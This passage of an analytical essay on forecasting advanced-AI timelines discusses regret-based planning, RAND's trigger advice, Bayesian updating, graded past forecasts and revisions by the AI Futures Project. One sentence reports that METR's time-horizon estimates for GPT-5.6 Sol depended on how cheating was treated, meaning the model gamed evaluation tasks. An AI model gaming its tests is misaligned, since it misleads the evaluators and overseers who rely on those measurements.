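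The two forecasters' disagreement affects the choice between acting now and preparing in stages, but both would reject waiting. If the chance of middle arrival is fixed at 30%, the best choice switches when the chance of early arrival passes 30%. The forecasters therefore only need to agree on whether the chance of early arrival is above or below 30%.

The table also shows the most it is worth giving up to settle the dispute. If each forecaster is equally likely to be right, acting now and preparing in stages both have an expected loss of 24. If the organisation could find out who was right before choosing, its expected loss would be 21, the average of 20 and 22. Knowing who is right is therefore worth up to 3, and less if finding out takes so long that the organisation is effectively waiting in the meantime.

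### RAND's advice on triggers

Sarma and colleagues apply similar ideas to AI. They recommend using forecasts to structure scenarios instead of planning around one date, much as defence planners prepare for a conflict over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is. Governments should start with investments that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, such as expertise in testing AI systems. For other policies, the timing should depend on the subject. Security measures should respond to what an AI system has been shown to do, even before the system is released. Policies on jobs can respond to job losses as they appear, but only if governments have already built the systems for benefits and retraining, which takes years.

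This is good advice, and it fits the example above, in which both forecasters favor some preparation over waiting. Their recommendation to set clear triggers for reassessing plans is harder to follow. One of their examples is AI completing, without human help, software projects that take several weeks. METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon ranged from about a day and a half of work to almost seven weeks, depending on how METR treated cheating, so two officials looking at the same test in June 2026 could disagree about whether it had set off the trigger.

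Their other example, AI automating more than half of AI research, has the same problem. Under Kwa's conversion, some published uplift estimates fall far below half and others far above it. A usable trigger has to specify the measurement, the body that makes it, and the rule for deciding doubtful cases.

Sarma and colleagues recognise some of this difficulty. In a later chapter they warn against treating indicators as trip wires, because AI has already passed several remarkable milestones without any dramatic change in policy. They would use indicators to organise regular assessments, without committing anyone to a response in advance. This avoids mistaken automatic responses, but if nobody is committed to anything, the assessments may not change policy either. A reasonable compromise is to commit in advance to making a decision within a set time after the trigger, without fixing what the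 decision will be.

Preparing in stages depends heavily on such triggers. Its loss of 35 under early arrival assumes that the organisation notices the signs and speeds up. If it misses them, the loss might be close to the 100 that comes from waiting. With q for the chance of missing them:

average loss under early arrival = 35 × (1 − q) + 100 × q = 35 + 65q

The plan's average regret in that case is 15 + 65q, which exceeds 20 when q is above about 8%. Someone trying to minimise the maximum regret would therefore prefer preparing in stages only if the trigger failed less than about 8% of the time. The forecaster who gives early arrival a 10% chance would prefer acting now only if the trigger failed more than 92% of the time.

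Sarma and colleagues disclose that they used GPT 5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 to generate most of their text, and that they had to correct invented references and overstated claims in the drafts. This is a reason to check the report's facts against their original sources, but less of a reason to reject its advice, since readers can judge the reasoning themselves. The report recommends that forecasting institutions be independent of the organisations whose futures they predict, but it was written largely with models from three such organisations, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

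### Planning for a broad range of dates

The case for preparing first for early arrival is that mistakes would be damaging and hard to undo, while testing capacity and expertise would stay useful even if AI came late. Sarma and colleagues also give the counterarguments that money spent on early arrival isn't available for present problems, and that premature regulation can favour large companies and discourage research. These drawbacks are easy to overlook because nobody can count the innovations that never happened. Taken too far, the argument from catastrophic risk could justify almost any amount of precaution.

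A planner doesn't have to settle this the same way for every project. Suppose a quick project is worth 1 whenever AI arrives, and a slow one, such as founding a research field, is worth 3 if it finishes in time and nothing otherwise. The slow project is better if it has more than a one-in-three chance of finishing in time. The AI Futures Project's three August forecasts put the chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 at 50%, 60% and nearly 90%. If a slow project would finish then and becomes useless once the Automated Coder arrives, its expected value is 1.5, 1.2 and about 0.3 respectively.

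An individual may have to pick one of the two projects, but a large funder can pay for both kinds. Funding both makes sense if the first few grants of each kind do more good than later ones. Since METR's November report, slow projects look less promising than these figures suggest. Sarma and colleagues also point out that if AGI arrives within a few years, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time, so they would prioritize the ones that can be done quickly.

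The late arrival of advanced AI requires its own preparation. According to the UK office's outlook for its slowest scenario, a slowdown could leave institutions more surprised by a later breakthrough and make it more likely that China overtakes the United States. Plans built around today's leading companies and governments might not suit those conditions, but general expertise and trained people would probably still be useful.

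### Who chooses the scenarios and losses

The main objection to robust decision making is that the result depends on which scenarios and losses the analyst chooses. In the worked example, the result changes easily. If the analyst leaves out late arrival, acting now is the best plan in both remaining columns. If preparing in stages has a loss of 45 under early arrival instead of 35, its maximum regret rises to 25, and acting now has the lowest maximum regret.

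Adding a plan that nobody would choose can even change which plan has the lowest maximum regret. For example, a crash programme with losses of 10, 60 and 60 would have a maximum regret of 50, too high for it to be chosen. But it would lower the smallest loss under early arrival from 20 to 10, which would raise the maximum regret of preparing in stages to 25 and leave that of acting now at 20. Acting now would then become the choice, although neither plan's losses had changed.

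Published scenario sets can invite the same mistake on a larger scale. The Centre for Future Generations' press release *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible, warns new scenario analysis* points to significant transformation in all five scenarios the centre examined. But the centre chose those scenarios partly for their relevance to policymakers, so it was unlikely to include a future in which little changes. Its scenarios therefore can't show that such a future is impossible. The claim that AI would transform society even without further breakthroughs may well be true, but it needs its own evidence.

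The RAND report also has this kind of gap. Sarma and colleagues consider it plausible that AI progress will stagnate but don't develop that scenario, so readers can't tell how much of their advice would still make sense in it.

Defenders of the method can reply that most of these objections apply to any decision method. Calculating expected losses requires the same list of futures and the same losses, plus probabilities that people may not agree on. Only the effect of the crash programme is specific to regret, and an analyst can guard against it by also reporting the losses themselves. Robust decision making at least puts the assumptions in a table, where critics can add a scenario or change a number and see whether the preferred choice changes.

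This reply is convincing if the analyst invites such changes and publishes the results. In the example, small changes reverse the choice between acting now and preparing in stages. The case against waiting is much stronger, because waiting has the highest maximum regret after each of the changes above and has the lowest expected loss only if the probability of early arrival is below about 7%. Someone who wants to wait would have to defend a probability that low or show that the losses in the table are wrong.

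## Scoring and updating forecasts

Near-term events can be evidence for one long-range forecast over another, but only if the forecasts gave those events different probabilities. A planner who gives early arrival a 5% chance today may therefore have to raise that figure next year.

### How far an event should move a forecast

Suppose a planner gives a fast model of AI progress a 30% chance of being right and a slow model 70%. The fast model gave some event an 80% chance of happening this year, and the slow model gave it 30%. If the event happens, Bayes' rule gives:

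P(fast model, given the event) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3) = 53%

If the event doesn't happen, the planner's probability for the fast model falls from 30% to 11%. If both models had given the event the same probability, the planner should stay at 30% whether or not it happened, however impressive the event was.

The new odds are the old odds multiplied by the ratio between the two probabilities, here 80/30, or about 2.7. Many scoring systems use the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened. The difference between two models' logarithmic scores is the logarithm of this ratio, so scoring two models and updating between them are the same calculation.

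Anthropic's Mythos model, which came out in spring 2026, was a striking event with a ratio close to 1. Todd pointed out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos could be the start of an acceleration or the result of an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic couldn't sustain. Both explanations predict one very good model, but they make different predictions about later models. Anthropic's later internal models kept up the faster pace, and The Indian Express quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. This later evidence could distinguish between the two explanations.

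Waiting can also help because rival trends diverge over time. METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, but noted, based on only six data points, that they might have been doubling every three to five months since 2024. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the January 2026 update confirmed the faster trend, with growth of about tenfold a year instead of 3.3-fold. The time horizons predicted by those two rates differ by a factor of only 1.3 after three months, which noisy measurements can easily hide, but by a factor of three after a year.

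Forecasters can also test rival curves on data they didn't use to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* did this for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of faster progress in three. A straight line followed by a steeper one predicted those three best, which favours a single increase in pace, apparently due to reasoning models, over continuous acceleration during the period studied. This doesn't rule out a later acceleration as AI takes over more of the research.

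### Who has been right so far

Participants in the 2022 persuasion tournament made near-term forecasts as well as forecasts for 2100, and in 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored a few dozen of the questions that had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual outcomes on three benchmarks and the International Mathematical Olympiad, while experts had given 24.6%.

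The institute found no relationship between participants' short-term accuracy and how high they rated the risk from AI. The results up to 2025 therefore don't show whose forecasts for 2100 deserve more trust.

The four AI questions favour the experts on AI progress, but it's easy to exaggerate how much. The experts' average probability was 2.5 times the superforecasters'. Someone who initially trusted the two groups equally would be 72% in favour of the experts after one result with that ratio, and 98% after four independent results. But all four results depended heavily on how quickly language models would get better at reasoning, so 72% is probably closer to the right figure.

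The institute's regular expert panel made similar mistakes. Benjamin Todd, a writer who sits on the panel, compared some of its forecasts, including his own, with what happened. These are some of the results that Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports:

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a set of hard maths problems, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
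| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd, well above average) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters), 6 hours (Todd) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

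Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and that AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

There are exceptions. Todd's own median forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. In a separate survey, forecasters expected a score of 88% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%. Most forecasters were also right that AI wouldn't have large effects on GDP or employment by now.

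Todd blames many of his misses on not knowing in early 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between it and the old trend. If other panelists did the same, their misses on maths, coding and time horizons are close to a single mistake. These misses are good evidence against a return to the old pace, but they provide little independent evidence about what happens after AI automates research.

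Forecasts made further ahead are rarer. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median date for AI solving a famous unsolved maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September 2026. Todd notes that nobody has formally validated it, which could take years. If the solution holds, the median was 28 years too late, which is a good reason to distrust the same survey's 2042 median for HLMI. But HLMI includes physical work, where progress may be slower, so the error doesn't justify subtracting 28 years from that date.

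Kokotajlo's 2021 story about the years to 2026 has a much better record, at least on technology. It predicted that chatbots would learn to reason through written notes and then become agents, and it gave a good estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024. But Nardo (2026) finds in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that the story's political, geopolitical and cultural forecasts mostly failed. Nardo thinks politics will increasingly decide how AI develops, so even an excellent record on technology is becoming a weaker guide to future accuracy.

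A forecast can also get the mechanism right and the date wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits Ajeya Cotra with anticipating in her 2020 model that more computing power would drive AI progress, but calls the model's 2050s date for AGI no longer plausible. (Cotra had moved the date to 2040 by 2022.) Because AGI hasn't arrived, the article's judgment about the date rests on newer forecasts.

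### Grading *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* made dozens of dated predictions, which allows a more detailed comparison. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, February 2026) estimated how fast each quantity had moved relative to the scenario, with 1 meaning on schedule and 0.5 meaning half as fast. The overall figure was about 0.65. Most of the scenario's qualitative predictions were on schedule.

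The individual results varied a lot. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score rose to 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's revenue reached about $20 billion a year, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. Grouping predictions into categories before combining them gave 0.58 to 0.66, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 0.75 and a median of 0.84. Time horizons scored 1.04 against the path the group's model implied, but 0.66 against the path the group had published, which contained an error.

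By August, the group's estimate was 0.7 to 0.9. Some of the increase may come from a change in the questions, because the group had dropped its predictions about computing power in late 2025 and about mid-2025 benchmarks, including SWE-bench, where progress had been slow.

Dividing the scenario's timetable by a pace converts that pace into a date. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which is 21 to 33 months after publication. At a pace of 0.65, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. At 0.9, it becomes roughly spring 2027 to spring 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo moved the 0.65 range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected slower growth in computing power and staff.

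This method assumes that the pace of the first year or two will continue, but the later part of the scenario depends on AI speeding up AI research, which the early predictions hardly tested. In February, the group thought uplift was lagging the scenario, mainly because it had lowered its estimate for early 2025. In November, it concluded from METR's report that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario, a change that could not be seen in the overall grade.

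The group graded its own work, which could introduce bias, but it published a spreadsheet of all the quantitative predictions so critics can check the grades.

### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* made clear in April 2025 that the scenario was faster than its authors expected. Kokotajlo's median had already moved from 2027 to 2028, and his co-authors had later ones. Since then, the project's forecasts have moved later and then earlier:

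| Date | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI in 2028 | AGI in 2031 | The models published with *AI 2027*, plus other considerations |
| July and August 2025 | AGI at the end of 2029 | AGI in 2033 | For Lifland, corrections to the model and evidence that AI slowed programmers down |
| November 2025 to January 2026 | AGI in 2030, then December 2030 | AGI in 2035 | For Lifland, results from the new model |
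| April 2026 | AGI about 1.5 years earlier | AGI about 1.5 years earlier | Faster growth in time horizons, impressive new models |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier | Uplift and revenue added as methods |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (previously around the end of 2028) | Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 (previously about 2030) | Mainly METR's report on Anthropic |

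The moves in 2025 came largely from changes to the model. For example, the AI Futures Project assumed a smaller early speed-up from AI in its December version. The later dates mostly did not reflect a slowdown in AI.

One reason for the 2025 delay was based on data, but it has since weakened. Lifland was presumably referring to METR's finding that programmers took 19% longer with AI in early 2025. In February, METR (2026) estimated that the programmers from that study who also joined a later one took 18% less time with AI. The 95% confidence interval runs from 38% less to 9% more, so the new result is weak evidence too.

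The change in April 2026 was mostly a response to data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That cut removes 1.6 doublings, which at his new rate accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half change in his forecast. Lifland's forecast moved by a similar amount without this adjustment, so the faster trend probably explains most of the change.

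The November update, *Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All*, appeared on 10 November 2026, five days after METR's report, and was still the AI Futures Project's latest timelines update on 18 November. Lifland and colleagues call METR's report the biggest single influence on their forecasts. They changed their forecasts mainly because AI already seems to be speeding up progress far more than they expected, and because the recent pace would probably produce a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 even if it got no faster.

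Lifland and colleagues updated their forecast on new data without changing the model's parameter ranges. They used only the simulations in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November, which gave a filtered date of February 2027. When they also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May, the date moved later, because growth from 1.2 to 1.7 in six months is slower than in most simulations that reach 1.7.

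Filtering like this applies Bayes' rule, but it treats METR's uncertain estimate as a fact. Suppose 4% of simulations have a speed-up of at least 1.7, and METR would report a result like this one 60% of the time if the speed-up were that large and 5% of the time if it were smaller. The report would then raise the probability of a speed-up that large from 4% to only 33%. These numbers are invented, and someone who trusted METR's methods more would get a higher probability, but a date calculated as if the speed-up were certain will be too early.

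The surprise is also a reason to trust the model less. It assigned a probability of less than 4% to a speed-up this large, so the odds of a rival model that assigned 20% being right, relative to this one, should rise by a factor of at least five. Lifland and colleagues explored why their model was wrong, but they call the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusions.

According to thezvi, the finding also surprised METR's own team, which hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year. This makes it less likely that METR found what it hoped to find.

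### Forecasts that moved later

Other forecasters besides the AI Futures Project also pushed their dates back in 2025. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian summary of an article in *The Guardian*, quotes Malcolm Murray, an author of the *International AI Safety Report*. He said many people had moved their forecasts later over the past year as they realised how uneven AI's abilities were.

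Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, may have updated his forecast. In April 2025, he put his median for an intelligence explosion in the later 2020s or early 2030s. By June 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* gave a 50% chance of AGI, meaning AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, by 2034 and a 25% chance by 2027. Because the two forecasts are for different events, he may not have changed his mind. The second forecast also predates METR's report.

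### What reversals can show

In the nine months to January 2026, Kokotajlo shifted his median date for AGI later by about two and a half years, then reversed most of that change before the end of the year. We should expect some movement from a good forecaster who keeps receiving evidence, so these revisions alone do not prove that such forecasts are worthless.

The passage of time alone can change a forecast. If AGI were equally likely to arrive in any given month, each month without it would push the median back by a month. That accounts for only nine months of the delay in Kokotajlo's forecast, so the rest reflects a change in his views.

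The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin published a test in 2021 for whether someone changes their forecasts too much. For an event with probability p, a consistent forecaster's changes should satisfy:

expected sum of squared changes = starting value of p(1 − p) − expected final value of p(1 − p)

Suppose a forecaster goes from 50% to 20% and then to 60%. The squared changes add up to 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, but the forecaster's uncertainty, measured by p(1 − p), has fallen only from 0.25 to 0.24. One case like this could be bad luck. The same pattern across many unrelated questions would show that the forecaster overreacts.

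Anyone can apply this test to the AI Futures Project if, at every update, it publishes its probability of AGI by a fixed date, such as the end of 2030, and not only its median. A poor result could also mean that the group kept finding mistakes in its models, which is a reason to doubt the models but not to stop correcting them.

A forecaster can also update too little. thezvi thinks many of the November changes corrected earlier failures to update, since AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. Repeated revisions in the same direction are a sign of this, because a forecaster who had fully absorbed the evidence couldn't predict the direction of the next revision. The project moved its forecasts later in every 2025 revision and earlier in every 2026 revision, which fits his complaint, but there are too few revisions to rule out chance.

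### Why the evidence can become harder to read

A benchmark becomes less useful for comparing forecasts as scores near its maximum. With a score of 94% on FrontierMath, forecasts of fast and slow progress both put next year's result between 94% and 100%, so the ratio of the probabilities they assign to the actual result is close to 1. The ceiling can also make progress look like it is slowing when it is still accelerating.

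Restraint by AI companies also makes evidence harder to interpret. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call. If progress slows in 2027, the cause could be a technical obstacle or a deliberate pause.

If the first example included a 50% chance of a pause that would prevent the event, the fast model's probability for the event would fall from 80% to 40%, and the slow model's from 30% to 15%. If the event doesn't happen and the planner can't tell whether there was a pause, the planner's confidence in the fast model should fall from 30% to 23%, instead of to 11% as it would with no chance of a pause. The evidence is weaker still if a pause is more likely when progress is fast. Companies could help by announcing when a pause starts and what it covers.

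Unreleased models cause the opposite problem, because progress continues without the public seeing it. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training three such models between July and October 2026, and they accounted for much of the acceleration that METR found.

Forecasts can also change what they predict. JD Vance, the US vice-president, appeared to refer to *AI 2027* in a May 2025 interview while discussing the AI race with China. Such a forecast could lead governments to slow AI down, which would make it look wrong, or to race, which would help it come true. In their November update, Lifland and colleagues call for a pause or substantial slowdown. OpenAI, by contrast, is trying to meet its own target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

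Publishing evidence about AI progress can also speed up that progress. KSL quotes Sam McCandlish explaining that Anthropic withheld the details of what is driving its speed-up partly because publishing them "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster". The concern may be fair, but withholding the details leaves forecasters with less to check.

The best way to prevent excuses for missed forecasts is to make the forecasts conditional in advance, for example by giving one probability if no company pauses and another if the leading companies do. Whether they pause then determines which forecast to score.

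### Indicators on which the models now differ

In late 2026, forecasters disagree less about whether progress has sped up than about whether it will keep speeding up. These indicators should help to tell:

| Indicator | If AI keeps accelerating research | If the speed-up levels off | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pace on its capabilities index | Well above twice the old rate by late 2027 | About twice the old rate, or lower | Covers only tasks that are easy to check |
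| Uplift in repeated randomised trials | Keeps doubling every few months | Grows slowly or stops | Programmers who rely on AI avoid taking part |
| Share of AI research done without people | Close to 100% in 2027 or 2028 | People still do important parts into the 2030s | Only the companies have the records |

The first indicator will take time to assess. If Anthropic stays at twice its old pace, it will make as much progress in the next year as it used to make in two. If its pace doubles again over that year, from two to four times the old rate, it will make 2.9 years' worth. After six months, the figures would be 1.0 and 1.2 years, too close to tell apart. METR's confidence interval for the past year's pace was 1.5 to 2.8 times the old rate, so even a full year may not be conclusive. Infobae adds that the baseline could be misleading, because METR thinks progress from 2023 to 2025 may have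 been unusually slow.

Forecasters could get an earlier answer by tracking the share of research that AI does without people. METR found that Anthropic's staff still mainly use AI as an assistant, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger role. If that share hardly grows by mid-2027, a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 will be much less plausible.

GDP and unemployment are poor indicators for this dispute, since forecasts of fast capability growth don't necessarily predict large economic effects in 2027. Alexander, for example, gives only a 25% chance that AI will be doing half of knowledge-work jobs less than three years after it becomes able to do 90% of them. Once AI can do that much, employment figures will be more useful for judging the view that adoption takes decades.

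Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two models, one that forecasts a 65% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027 and one that forecasts a 5% chance. If none exists by then, and nobody has deliberately slowed development, the planner's confidence in the faster model should fall from 50% to 27%. If one does exist, that confidence should rise to 93%.
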